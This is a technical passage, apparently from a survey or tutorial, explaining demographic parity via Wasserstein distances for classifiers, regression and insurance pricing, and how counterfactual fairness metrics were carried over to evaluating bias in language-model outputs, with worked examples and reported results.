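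The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest disparity at any threshold, doesn't have this problem, since it is 0.5 both before and after the shrinking. However, it ignores how far apart the scores are. If everyone in group $a$ scores 0.50 and everyone in group $b$ scores 0.51, it takes its maximum value of 1, while the Wasserstein-1 distance is only 0.01. The Wasserstein-1 distance is useful in practice because it accounts for how close scores are, and two finite samples of scores may have no value in common even when they come from nearly the same distribution.

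### The target that changes the fewest decisions

Many common distributions would achieve strong parity. The bank could give everybody a score of 0.5, for example, but the scores would then be useless. Jiang and colleagues choose the distribution that changes the fewest decisions, averaged over people and thresholds:

$$\bar{p} = \arg\min_{p} \sum_{a} P(A=a)\, W_1(p_{S_a}, p)$$

This is the Wasserstein-1 barycenter, a kind of weighted center of the groups' distributions. Each term is a group's share of the population times the expected share of that group's decisions that change.

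With two groups of different sizes, the barycenter is the larger group's distribution. Suppose group $a$ makes up 70 percent of the applicants in the example. Moving group $b$ to group $a$'s scores changes $0.3 \times 0.3 = 9$ percent of decisions on average. Moving both groups halfway, to 0.25 and 0.75, changes 15 percent, and moving group $a$ to group $b$'s scores changes 21 percent. If the groups were equally large, all three options would change 15 percent. With more than two groups, the barycenter is still the largest group's distribution if that group contains over half of the people. Minimizing changes can therefore make the majority's scores the standard for everyone, which needs a separate moral defense.

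### Penalized regression and quantile matching

The first of their two methods changes how the classifier learns. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of an applicant's features and converts it into a score between 0 and 1. Training normally looks for weights $\theta$ that minimize a prediction loss $J(\theta)$. Jiang and colleagues add a penalty:

$$\alpha J(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\,\beta \sum_a W_1(\hat{p}_{S_a}, \bar{p})$$

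Here $\hat{p}_{S_a}$ is the distribution of scores for group $a$ in the training data, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between accuracy and parity. At each step, the program pairs every group's scores with the barycenter's by rank. It then adjusts the weights to bring the paired scores closer together and reduce the prediction loss. Because the pairing only requires sorting, each step takes about 0.02 seconds. In the experiments, the program computed the barycenter once, at the start of training.

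A "demographically blind" version leaves the sensitive attribute out of the features. The bank still needs to know people's groups to train the model, but not to decide on a new applicant.

Quantile matching converts the classifier's scores without changing the classifier itself. An applicant at the 80th percentile of her own group receives the score at the 80th percentile of the barycenter. This is quick and keeps the order within each group, apart from ties, but it requires the bank to know each applicant's group. Two applicants with the same original score can also receive different converted scores, which conflicts with individual fairness just as separate thresholds do. Buyl and De Bie (2022) object in *Optimal Transport of Classifiers to Fairness* that fairness methods usually just rescale scores and ignore how similar members of different groups are to each other.

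The method keeps the order within each group, but strong parity doesn't require this, so it doesn't by itself prevent the self-fulfilling prophecy that Dwork and colleagues described.

### Results on four data sets

Jiang and colleagues tested both methods on four public data sets:

- Adult: predict whether each of 48,842 people earns over $50,000, with four groups by race and gender.
- Bank Marketing: predict which of 41,188 people will subscribe to a term deposit, with five age groups.
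- German Credit: predict which of 1,000 loan applicants are good risks, with two age groups.
- Communities & Crime: predict which of 1,994 communities have a crime rate above the 70th percentile, with eight groups by racial composition.

For comparison, they adapted a method from Hardt and colleagues that corrects a single threshold. It adds a constant to every score in a group so that the group's own threshold becomes 0.5.

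| Data set | Method | Error at 0.5 | Average error | Disparity at 0.5 | All-threshold disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | No constraint | 0.142 | 0.198 | 0.413 | 0.806 |
| | One threshold | 0.165 | 0.289 | 0.327 | 1.058 |
| | Penalty | 0.199 | 0.208 | 0.014 | 0.044 |
| | Quantile matching | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.013 | 0.042 |
| Bank Marketing | No constraint | 0.094 | 0.138 | 0.135 | 0.61 |
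| | One threshold | 0.097 | 0.181 | 0.018 | 1.057 |
| | Penalty | 0.114 | 0.151 | 0.001 | 0.050 |
| | Quantile matching | 0.100 | 0.144 | 0.016 | 0.062 |
| German Credit | No constraint | 0.248 | 0.319 | 0.124 | 0.103 |
| | One threshold | 0.248 | 0.333 | 0.056 | 0.045 |
| | Penalty | 0.306 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.003 |
| | Quantile matching | 0.258 | 0.327 | 0.068 | 0.023 |
| Communities & Crime | No constraint | 0.116 | 0.195 | 0.581 | 7.649 |
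| | One threshold | 0.321 | 0.441 | 0.226 | 2.679 |
| | Penalty | 0.313 | 0.315 | 0 | 0.039 |
| | Quantile matching | 0.321 | 0.363 | 0.226 | 0.680 |

The last column adds up the Wasserstein-1 distances between all pairs of groups, so it can exceed 1. Bank Marketing has ten pairs, so its total of 0.61 without constraints averages 0.061 per pair. The disparity at 0.5 adds up how far each group's rate is from the overall rate, so the last two columns are not on the same scale.

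On Bank Marketing, correcting one threshold cut the disparity at that threshold from 0.135 to 0.018 but raised the all-threshold measure from 0.61 to 1.057. The correction also worsened the all-threshold measure on Adult but improved it on the other two data sets. To see how the measure can worsen, suppose each group has ten people, nine of whom score 0.1. The tenth scores 0.6 in group $a$ and 0.4 in group $b$. Adding 0.2 to every score in group $b$ equalizes the approval rates at a threshold of 0.5, but it also creates a 0.2 gap between the nine people in each group who had matching scores, so the Wasserstein-1 distance rises from 0.02 to 0.18.

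An alternative to comparing whole distributions is to constrain many thresholds at once, which Jiang and colleagues tried by requiring nearly equal rates at 21 thresholds during training. Compared with constraining one threshold, this gave a lower all-threshold measure on German Credit and Communities & Crime but a higher one on Adult (0.203 against 0.166) and Bank Marketing (0.184 against 0.076). The Wasserstein penalty did better than either constraint on all four datasets.

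On the Adult dataset, the penalty reduced the measure of disparity across all thresholds from 0.806 to 0.044. The error at a threshold of 0.5 rose from 0.142 to 0.199, but the average error over thresholds rose only from 0.198 to 0.208. Quantile matching reached about the same parity with a smaller error at 0.5. The blind version of the penalty reduced the disparity measure to 0.023, with an error of 0.230.

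Some of the other results are less impressive when compared with a trivial classifier. In Communities & Crime, about 30 percent of communities count as high-crime, so a classifier that never predicts high crime has an error of about 0.30 and satisfies parity perfectly. The penalized classifier had an error of 0.313 and no disparity at a threshold of 0.5. On German Credit, where 30 percent of applicants are bad risks, its error was 0.306, again with no disparity. It may have given nearly everyone the same answer at that threshold. Jiang and colleagues chose the settings with the best all-threshold parity, so a milder penalty might have kept more accuracy.

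They also prove that parity in a large enough sample carries over to new people. For two groups, their formula requires about 28,000 people in each to ensure, with 95 percent probability, that the average distance to the barycenter is at most 0.1 larger than in the sample. This bound is conservative, since the German Credit classifier was trained on 670 people and still did well on the test set.

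### Salaries and insurance premiums

Many systems predict a quantity, such as a salary, and use it directly. There is then no threshold at all, and comparing distributions is the natural way to apply parity. Chiappa, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *A General Approach to Fairness with Optimal Transport*, extended the approach to such regression problems and to nonlinear models. Regression usually minimizes squared errors, so they replaced the Wasserstein-1 distance with the Wasserstein-2 distance. If $Q_a(u)$ is the score at rank $u$ in group $a$, with ranks running from 0 to 1, the two distances are

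$$W_1 = \int_0^1 |Q_a(u) - Q_b(u)|\, du, \qquad W_2^2 = \int_0^1 \left(Q_a(u) - Q_b(u)\right)^2 du$$

Comparing whole score distributions affects the choice of target distribution. The Wasserstein-2 barycenter is a weighted average of the groups' scores at each rank, so using it as the target shifts both groups' scores.

Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, proved that this average gives the most accurate predictions possible under strong parity. Suppose a minority makes up 20 percent of candidates. A minority candidate at the 70th percentile of her group has a predicted market salary of \$40,000, and a majority candidate at the same rank has one of \$50,000. The optimal fair prediction for both is

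$$0.2 \times 40{,}000 + 0.8 \times 50{,}000 = 48{,}000$$

The Wasserstein-1 target would instead raise the minority candidate to \$50,000 and leave the majority candidate alone. This involves less total change, but its squared error is larger than that of raising the minority by \$8,000 and lowering the much larger majority by \$2,000. Under the latter adjustment, an employer who hires one candidate from each group pays \$6,000 more than the market predictions imply, but the minority's gains and the majority's losses cancel out across the whole pool.

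The theorem also gives the exact price of strong parity. With two groups that make up shares $p_a$ and $p_b$ of the population, the mean squared error rises by

$$p_a\, p_b\, W_2^2$$

where $W_2$ is the distance between the groups' distributions of optimal predictions. Partial corrections are cheap by this measure. Moving each group halfway to the barycenter halves the distance between them for a quarter of the price. Chiappa and colleagues built a method on such partial moves, with a setting $t$ that runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (full matching).

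In their tests, full matching raised the mean squared error from 1.210 to 1.374 on data from a long-running survey of young Americans. The error more than tripled on law school data, from 0.059 to 0.211, and on Communities & Crime, from 0.020 to 0.063. They divided the squared distances between groups by the spread of the scores, so a method couldn't look fair just by shrinking its predictions. One rival method did shrink its predictions on the crime data, and the remaining gap between groups was large relative to the spread.

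Chzhen and colleagues also showed that quantile matching works with any predictor, however inaccurate. If the smaller group in a sample has $N$ people, the expected largest disparity across all thresholds is at most $6/\sqrt{N+1}$, or about 0.06 for 10,000 people. The sample needs only features and group membership, not true outcomes.

Motor insurance illustrates the difference between equal means and equal distributions. In the French data that Charpentier and colleagues studied, 8.94 percent of men and 8.20 percent of women made a claim in a year, against 8.67 percent overall. An insurer can equalize the average premium by raising every woman's premium by 5.8 percent and lowering every man's by 3 percent. They call equal averages "weak" demographic parity and equal distributions "strong" demographic parity. They achieve the strong form with the Wasserstein-2 barycenter, and the insurer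 still collects the same total.

The barycenter can correct different scores by different percentages. With one model, a random forest, the correction raised a woman's predicted claim probability of 10 percent to 12.8 percent, but raised one of 20 percent to only 21.1 percent.

The names for these conditions vary. For example, *Constrained Reweighting of Distributions* (2023) uses "demographic parity" for the condition that Jiang and colleagues call "strong demographic parity."

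| Condition | What different works call it |
|---|---|
| Equal approval rates at one threshold | "Demographic parity" (Jiang and colleagues) |
| Equal means | "Demographic parity" (Chiappa and colleagues), "weak demographic parity" (Charpentier and colleagues), "demographic parity in expectation" (*Constrained Reweighting of Distributions*) |
| Equal distributions | "Strong demographic parity" (Jiang, Chiappa, Charpentier and their colleagues), "(strong) Demographic Parity" (Chzhen and colleagues), "demographic parity" (*Constrained Reweighting of Distributions*) |

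For yes-or-no predictions, the first two conditions are the same because the mean of a set of zeros and ones is the share of ones. They differ for continuous scores, and a paper that reports "demographic parity" may have compared only averages. "Strong" can also mean strict. For example, *Learning Pareto manifolds in high dimensions* (2025) calls ordinary demographic parity "quite strong" because it requires exact equality.

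### What parity must cost in accuracy

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when true outcomes differ between groups. For yes-or-no decisions, Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that under demographic parity the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in their base rates, meaning the shares with a positive true outcome. Suppose 60 percent of group $a$ and 30 percent of group $b$ would repay a loan, and the bank approves a share $r$ of both. Its error rate in each group is at least the gap between the approval rate and the repayment rate, so the sum is at least

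$$|r - 0.6| + |r - 0.3| \ge 0.3$$

At least one group must therefore have an error rate of 15 percent or more, but the overall error rate can be much lower. If group $b$ makes up a tenth of the applicants and the bank approves 60 percent of each group, it could make no mistakes in group $a$ and be wrong about 30 percent of group $b$, for an overall error rate of 3 percent.

Zhao extended the bound to regression, for predictors that don't use the sensitive attribute directly. Under strong parity, the groups' mean absolute errors add up to at least the Wasserstein-1 distance between their distributions of true outcomes. That distance can be positive even when the groups' average outcomes are equal. If the true outcomes had the distributions in the opening example, the two errors would sum to at least 0.3.

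These bounds allow for parity at one threshold without increasing error. Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, worked out the lowest possible error rate under demographic parity for any number of groups and classes. They found that the extra error from requiring parity can be zero even if the groups have different distributions of true probabilities.

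The opening example is such a case if its scores are the true probabilities of repayment and the bank regards both kinds of mistake as equally costly. The best threshold is then 0.5 in both groups, which already satisfies parity. Strong parity would still make the scores less accurate. With groups of equal size, the Wasserstein-2 barycenter has scores of 0.25 and 0.75, which raise the mean squared error by $0.25 \times 0.3^2 = 0.0225$. Decisions at the 0.5 threshold stay the same, but the scores are no longer calibrated. An applicant with a score of 0.75 has a 60 percent chance of repaying in group $a$ and a 90 percent chance in group $b$, yet a lender who sets interest rates by these scores would charge both the same rate.

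## How were the criteria carried over to generated text?

Researchers applied parity to generated text by replacing the loan applicant with a prompt. They wrote prompts that differed only in the words naming a group. Two such prompts form a counterfactual prompt pair. They then had a language model continue each prompt many times and compared the results using a scorer, which is a program or judge that turns a text into a number.

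Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, used this design without connecting it to parity. They wrote ten templates, such as "XYZ worked as" and "XYZ was known for", and replaced XYZ with "The woman", "The Black person" and four other groups. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, completed them, and a classifier labeled each continuation as positive, negative or neutral toward the group. GPT-2 wrote more negatively about Black people than White people, and about gay people than straight people. It wrote more negatively about women than men when the template was about jobs, but more negatively about men when the template was about how others regard a person.

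### From a word swap to a distance

*Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) connected strong demographic parity to generated text. Its figures come from models that are now obsolete, but its method is still in use. The method has four steps.

1. Take a prompt $x$ that names a group $a$, and replace every word for that group with the matching word for another group. This gives the counterfactual prompt $\tilde{x}$. The word list for "male" might contain "he", "his", "husband" and "Paul", so one swap can change several words.
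2. Sample many continuations of both prompts.
3. Score the sentiment of each continuation from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The score $S(x)$ is random because the continuation is random.
4. Compare the distributions of $S(x)$ and $S(\tilde{x})$, written $P_S(x)$ and $P_S(\tilde{x})$, by their Wasserstein-1 distance.

As with loan scores, this distance equals the disparity averaged over all thresholds.

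In the paper's opening example, the largest version of GPT-2 wrote 1,000 continuations each of "My friend is a baker, and we" and "My friend is an accountant, and we". The baker continuations were more positive, and the distance between the two sets of sentiment scores was 0.13. This means that if you pick a threshold at random between 0 and 1 and count every continuation scoring above it as positive, the shares of positive continuations for the two prompts differ by 13 percentage points on average. Sampling noise alone would produce a much smaller distance, about 0.014 on average for two sets of 1,000 continuations of the same prompt if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

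Huang and colleagues call a model counterfactually fair for sentiment if the distance is below some chosen $\epsilon$ for every swap. They present this as a form of individual fairness in which prompts count as similar if they share all their non-sensitive words. This avoids having to find a metric for similarity between prompts, because the condition covers only word swaps and allows the same $\epsilon$ for each.

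Yeo and Chen (2020), in *Defining and Evaluating Fair Natural Language Generation*, kept the metric. For a scorer $b$ and a model $C$, they required

$$\left|\mathbb{E}[b(C(u))] - \mathbb{E}[b(C(v))]\right| \le d(u,v)$$

for all prompts $u$ and $v$. They didn't construct a general $d$, and pointed out that counting changed words is not enough, because "woman" is one word away from both "man" and "potato". In their experiment they compared prompts like "She works as" and "He works as", and scored how strongly a word-embedding model associates the resulting profession with women. GPT-2's average was 0.096 for female prompts and 0.009 for male ones. When they repeated the analysis with embeddings from which gender stereotypes had been partly removed, the gap shrank from 0.087 to 0.022. They had only 25 samples per prompt.

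Yeo and Chen also note that a model is fair by their definition if it writes the same sentence for every prompt. Such a model is also fair by Huang and colleagues' definition.

### Averaging by prompt or by group

Huang and colleagues summarize many comparisons in two metrics. For both, lower values mean smaller gaps. With $M$ templates and $K$ values of the sensitive attribute, the individual metric is the average distance over all pairs of values within each template:

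$$\text{I.F.} = \frac{2}{M K (K-1)} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{a < \tilde{a}} W_1\!\left(P_S(x^m_a), P_S(x^m_{\tilde{a}})\right)$$

Here $x^m_a$ is template $m$ with value $a$ filled in. The group metric first pools the continuations from all templates. It then compares each subgroup's pooled distribution $P_S^a$ with the distribution $P_S^*$ for the whole evaluation set:

$$\text{G.F.} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{a} W_1\!\left(P_S^a, P_S^*\right)$$

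They wrote ten templates for each of three attributes and sampled 1,000 continuations of every completed prompt, each up to 50 tokens long.

| Attribute | Values | Example template | Subgroups in the group metric | Continuations per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 10 | "People from ___ are" | Each country | 100,000 |
| Occupation | 29 | "Working as a/an ___ is" | Each occupation | 290,000 |
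| Name | 34 | "My coworker, ___, is a" | 17 female names, 17 male names | 340,000 |

The choice of values affects the results. Huang and colleagues tried a long list of countries and kept those that tended to produce the most positive or most negative text, among them Syria, Libya, Denmark and Iceland, so the average distance is probably larger than it would be for a random selection of countries. The names come from several ethnic groups in the United States, but the group metric pools them by gender, so it doesn't measure gaps between "Jake" and "Jamal".

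In most comparisons, GPT-2 had larger gaps on both metrics than two models that Huang and colleagues trained, one on news articles and one on Wikipedia. They suggest this may be because GPT-2 was trained on data from the web.

The group metric can be zero even when there is a large gap for every prompt. Suppose there are only two templates and all continuations of a prompt get the same score.

| Template | Female name | Male name | Distance |
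|---|---|---|---|
| "The manager said ___ is a" | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| "My best friend, ___, is a" | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Both pooled | Half 0.3, half 0.7 | Half 0.3, half 0.7 | 0 |

The individual metric is 0.4 and the group metric is 0. Someone who uses the model to draft performance reviews would see only the first row. The reversal in Sheng and colleagues' gender results suggests that opposite gaps also occur in practice, though they rarely cancel exactly.

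The group metric also depends on the mix of templates. Adding a third template that repeats the pattern of the first leaves the individual metric at 0.4 but raises the group metric to 0.067. Pooling can shrink gaps but never enlarge them, so when every value is its own subgroup, the group metric can't exceed the individual one. Part of the difference between the two metrics also comes from their definitions. With two subgroups of equal size, each makes up half the evaluation set, so its distance to the whole set is half the distance between the subgroups.

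The method is still in use under other names. *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) lists it as "Counterfactual Sentiment Bias". Bouchard's *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) includes a version called "Counterfactual Sentiment Parity" in a software library. His formula compares the scores of all outputs for one group with those of all outputs for the other, so opposite gaps can cancel out here too. He argues that developers should use prompts from their own application instead of a standard set. When he tested five models on five sets of prompts, his library's bias and fairness metrics varied far more between sets of prompts than between models.

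### What changed in the transfer

Jiang and colleagues compared scores given to people and communities, but here the group is only a word in the prompt. The distance of 0.13 therefore measures a difference in what the model writes, and whether anyone is worse off depends on how people use the text.

The comparison has also become an experiment, because researchers swap a word and hold the rest of the prompt fixed. Any gap beyond sampling noise must therefore come from the swap. In bank lending, applicants also differ in income, debts and much else, and any of these differences may explain a gap in approval rates. Short prompt templates, however, leave out most of the details that go along with group membership in real text, so a model that writes about "she" and "he" in the same way would pass the test even if it reacts badly to "maternity leave".

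Finally, the score comes from a different source. A credit classifier's score is its own estimate that the applicant will repay, but a language model doesn't rate its text for sentiment, so researchers use a separate program. Some of the measured gap between groups may therefore come from the scorer, which is why Huang and colleagues repeated their measurements with three scorers. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses another check. It swaps the group words in the responses a model wrote for one group, then compares their scores with those of the responses written for the other group, all under the same prompt. The scorer's input then contains the same group words for both sets of responses.

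An outside score also rules out quantile matching, the simplest way to achieve parity. A bank can use it because replacing a score of 0.4 with 0.6 changes the bank's decision, but raising a paragraph's sentiment score doesn't change the text.

### Counterfactual fairness for people and for words

The term "counterfactual fairness" comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, who defined it for decisions about people. A prediction is fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. To write this as a formula, let $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ be the prediction after changing the person's group to $a'$ and letting all the effects of that change play out, while background factors that nobody observes stay as they are. For a person with features $x$ in group $a$, the condition is

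$$P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a)$$

for every possible prediction $y$ and every other group $a'$.

In one of their examples, an insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race like red cars more than others do, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. To put numbers on this, let $U$ be a driver's aggressiveness, let $A$ be 1 for that race and 0 for everyone else, and let the preference for red be $X = U + A$. Take a driver with $A = 1$ and $X = 3$. The calculation has three steps:

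1. Abduction: infer the background factor from the evidence, which gives $U = 3 - 1 = 2$.
2. Action: set $A$ to 0.
3. Prediction: recompute everything that depends on $A$. The preference for red falls to 2.

A premium based on $X$ alone would fall from 3 to 2, so it is unfair to this driver. A premium based on $X - A$ is 2 either way. The insurer therefore needs to know the driver's race to set a fair premium. The fair premium here also satisfies demographic parity, because aggressiveness has the same distribution in both groups.

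The insurer has to assume a causal model, and a different model could lead to a different verdict. With a language model, researchers can change the prompt and run the model again. But swapping a word changes much less than changing the driver's race does in the insurance example, where the preference for red cars changes too. Changing "Emily" to "Jake" in a biography leaves the women's hockey team in the next sentence, unless the word list covers it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say that their causal graph represents the language model, not the process that generated the data.

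Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, had already made the move from people to words. They studied a classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98 percent chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2 percent. Their condition, counterfactual token fairness, is

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon$$

for every text $x$ and every text $x'$ that results from swapping identity terms. A classifier gives each text one fixed score, so a simple difference is enough. Huang and colleagues replaced it with the Wasserstein-1 distance because a prompt has many possible continuations. If all continuations of each prompt had the same score, the two conditions would be the same, apart from the boundary case.

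Garg and colleagues change only words, which they argue is a well-defined operation. The narrower definition therefore avoids an objection from many social scientists, who regard race as socially constructed and doubt that it makes sense to change a person's race while keeping everything else about them the same.

Their results also show that equal scores do not guarantee accurate ones. One of their methods replaced every identity term with the same placeholder, which reduced the average gap on short non-toxic comments from 0.140 to zero. The classifier then gave both sentences a 61 percent chance of being toxic, so at a threshold of 0.5 it now misclassified both.

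### What a word swap isolates

Swapping a word to change the group can change other things too. "Jamal" and "Jake" also differ in how often they occur in the training data and in what readers associate with them. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every such edit makes incidental changes in wording along with the change in attribute, and that language models react to almost any change in wording. Researchers should therefore compare the effect of a swap with the effect of a harmless edit.

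They tested this on 919 medical exam questions. Changing the patient's gender changed the model's answer in 14.9 percent of cases, but merely paraphrasing a sentence did so in 14.1 percent, a statistically indistinguishable rate. They then reanalyzed an earlier study that had reported models to be sensitive to patients' gender and to the style of the text, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. Their method does detect bias in other data, finding a clear effect of gender when models had to guess people's occupations from short biographies.

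A rate of change doesn't show the direction of the changes. A gender swap might consistently produce worse advice for women, while paraphrases might change answers just as often but in no particular direction. Yang and colleagues therefore also use a regression that estimates the direction of an effect. Huang and colleagues' metrics have the same limitation, since a distance is never negative and so doesn't indicate which group the text favors. The 0.13 for the baker and the accountant would also be easier to interpret next to the distance between two paraphrases of the same prompt.

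A word swap also doesn't show how one particular text would have read. Huang and colleagues sample new continuations after the swap, which is enough to compare distributions. A counterfactual in Kusner and colleagues' sense would keep the background factors fixed, which for a language model include the random numbers that selected each token. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this with a sampler that adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. To generate the counterfactual text, they change a word and reuse the random numbers, so the new text tends to stay close to the original. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to texts whose random numbers nobody recorded, by inferring values that could have produced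 those texts.

The two approaches can disagree. Suppose that half of the continuations for each group score 0.2 and half score 0.8, but that swapping the word turns every 0.2 into a 0.8 and vice versa. The distributions are identical, so the distance is 0, yet every text's score changes by 0.6. Matching each text with its counterfactual is one way of pairing the two sets, and the Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average difference in score over all possible pairings. The average change in individual texts' scores is therefore at least as large as the distance. It depends partly on the sampler, because different samplers can draw tokens with the same probabilities and still produce different counterfactual texts.

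Comparing single responses without fixing the random numbers is riskier. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a testing tool that scores how similar in meaning the two responses to a prompt pair are, and counts a "fairness bug" when the score falls below a threshold such as 0.9. Two responses to the same prompt can also differ that much, so the count needs a baseline from repeated responses to the same prompt.

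### Score parity

Sicilia and Alikhani (2023), in *Learning to Generate Equitable Text in Dialogue from Biased Training Data*, proposed a more general criterion that doesn't need prompt pairs. Let $D$ be a dialogue, and let $A$ be 1 if its context involves the protected group and 0 otherwise. For example, the context could be a photograph, with $A = 1$ if it shows a woman. For a scorer $s$ with values between 0 and 1, score parity holds if

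$$\mathbb{E}[s(D,0) \mid A=0] = \mathbb{E}[s(D,1) \mid A=1]$$

The parity gap $\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the two sides. For an attribute with several values, such as religion, each group is compared in turn with everyone else.

The meaning of parity depends on the scorer. If $s$ does not use $A$ and returns only 0 or 1, for example 1 when a text is toxic and 0 otherwise, score parity is ordinary demographic parity. Unlike in lending, where a classifier is trained to judge a given set of applicants, the scorer here is given and the trained model produces the texts it scores.

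Demographic parity makes little sense for some properties of language. Applied to the use of female words, it would require dialogues about men to contain "she" as often as dialogues about women. For such cases Sicilia and Alikhani use a scorer that counts errors:

$$s(D,A) = |A - v(D)|$$

Here $v(D)$ is 1 if the dialogue contains a female word and 0 otherwise. The score is 1 if the system leaves out a female word when the context calls for one, or uses one when the context doesn't. Score parity then requires equal error rates, which the paper calls accuracy parity. A system that always errs also satisfies it, so the error rates themselves still matter.

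With a scorer such as sentiment, score parity compares only averages, like the "weak" demographic parity of Charpentier and colleagues. Suppose every text about one group is neutral, with a score of 0.5, while half the texts about another group are glowing (0.9) and half are hostile (0.1). The averages are equal, but the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two score distributions is 0.4, and only the second group has hostile texts written about it. To recover strong demographic parity, one would have to require score parity for the scorer "is the sentiment above $\tau$?" at every threshold $\tau$.

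Score parity also lacks the control of an experiment. Photographs of women and men may differ in setting, activity and number of people, and any of these could contribute to the gap in scores.

### Learning from unbalanced dialogues

Sicilia and Alikhani then ask when a system can learn equitable language from biased data. They measure how far it is from a goal by the test divergence,

$$\mathrm{TD} = \mathbb{E}\left|s(D,A) - s(\hat{D},A)\right|$$

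where $D$ is a dialogue from the goal distribution and $\hat{D}$ is the system's dialogue in the same context. If the goal satisfies score parity and contains both values of $A$ equally often, the system's parity gap is at most twice the test divergence. To see why, let $e_0$ and $e_1$ be the average differences in score for $A=0$ and $A=1$. Both groups have the same average score under the goal, and the system's averages are at most $e_0$ and $e_1$ away from it. The gap between them is therefore at most $e_0 + e_1$, which is twice the test divergence.

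Their second theorem concerns human dialogues that are biased in one specific way: some groups appear more often than others, but people speak appropriately in each context. A corpus might contain many more conversations about male doctors than female ones, yet use the right pronoun in all of them. If contexts involving each group also look the same in the data as in the goal, then with probability $1-\delta$

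$$2\beta\,\mathrm{TD}_{\text{goal}} \le \mathrm{TD}_{\text{data}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log|\Theta| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of the rarer value of $A$, $m$ is the number of dialogues, and $|\Theta|$ is the number of parameter settings available in training. With unlimited data the last term disappears. If a third of the contexts involve women and the divergence on the human data is 0.1, the divergence from the balanced goal is at most 0.15 and the parity gap is at most 0.3. Imitating people more closely can therefore be enough to make a system more equitable.

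The theorem gives a weak numerical guarantee for neural networks. A divergence can't exceed 1, but with a million 32-bit parameters, the last term alone stays above 1 until there are about 11 million dialogues. The theorem is more useful for showing that discarding dialogues to balance the groups might do more harm than good, because it makes $m$ smaller.

These ideas were tested on GuessWhat?!, a game in which one player asks questions to identify an object in a picture. Pictures with men outnumber those with women two to one. The baseline method, CL, learns from human games and then practices against another program. A second method, LEATHER, mixes human games back into the practice phase. A third, DS, does the same but discards games to balance the genders. Lower scores are better, except for the human ratings.

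| Method | Gap, female words | Test divergence, female words | Gap, male words | Test divergence, male words | Human-rated correct use, female / male |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CL | 52.6 | 28.8 | 23.7 | 33.5 | 52% / 72% |
| LEATHER | 29.1 | 27.2 | 14.7 | 29.7 | 68% / 64% |
| DS | 35.8 | 28.9 | 2.3 | 30.7 | 66% / 66% |

Sicilia and Alikhani write that LEATHER improved on CL across all metrics, but its human rating for male words fell from 72 to 64 percent. Two annotators rated 50 dialogues each per method, so a drop of that size could be due to chance.

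The smaller gap for female words is also less of an improvement than it looks. The labels for $A$ come from the words people used in the human games, so those games count as almost free of errors, and the test divergence is roughly the system's own average error rate. That rate fell only from 28.8 to 27.2, so if the gap nearly halved, one kind of error must have become rarer and the other more common.

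The evidence against balancing the data is mixed. DS had a larger gap than LEATHER for female words but a much smaller one for male words. It also won more games, with an accuracy of 58.0 percent against 56.9, and repeated its questions less often. The equity results come from one training run per method. The labeling scheme was designed so that the human data would satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Ordinary conversations may not satisfy them, and Sicilia and Alikhani advise checking this for each new data set.

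## Which property of a text should be compared, and how well can it be measured?

Suppose Mary and John each ask a chatbot which career to train for. Mary always gets the reply "You're patient and good with people, so you'd make a wonderful nurse", while John always gets "You're clever and good with people, so you'd make a wonderful surgeon". A sentiment scorer might give both replies 0.9. The Wasserstein-1 distance between Mary's scores and John's is then 0, so the chatbot satisfies strong demographic parity for sentiment. But if a different scorer returns 1 for a reply that recommends nursing and 0 for any other, the distance is 1, the largest possible value for scores between 0 and 1. A claim that a model satisfies parity is therefore incomplete unless the scorer is specified.

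### A bound that covers every scorer

Write $P_a$ and $P_b$ for the distributions of complete texts that a model produces for two groups, and $D_{\mathrm{tv}}$ for the total variation distance between them. For every scorer $s$ with values between 0 and 1,

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{w \sim P_a}[s(w)] - \mathbb{E}_{w \sim P_b}[s(w)]\right| \le D_{\mathrm{tv}}(P_a, P_b)$$

We can see why by turning $P_a$ into $P_b$, moving probability from texts that are more common for group $a$ to texts that are more common for group $b$. The amount moved is the total variation distance. Any two scores differ by at most 1, so the average score changes by at most this amount. This is Dwork and colleagues' post-processing property applied to a scorer. The argument also works for a scorer that outputs 1 when the original score is above $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, so the same bound applies to the disparity at every threshold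 and to the Wasserstein-1 distance.

The scorer that returns 1 for exactly those texts that are more common for group $a$ always reaches the bound, so the total variation distance is the largest gap possible under any scorer. Parity under a single scorer does not limit the gap under other scorers, as Mary and John's replies show.

In practice, researchers can't compute this distance, because sampled texts rarely repeat. They can show that it is large by training a program to guess the group from the text. If the program's average error is 30 percent, the error formula from Feldman and colleagues implies that the distance is at least $1 - 2 \times 0.3 = 0.4$. If the program guesses poorly, the distance may still be large, since a better program might succeed.

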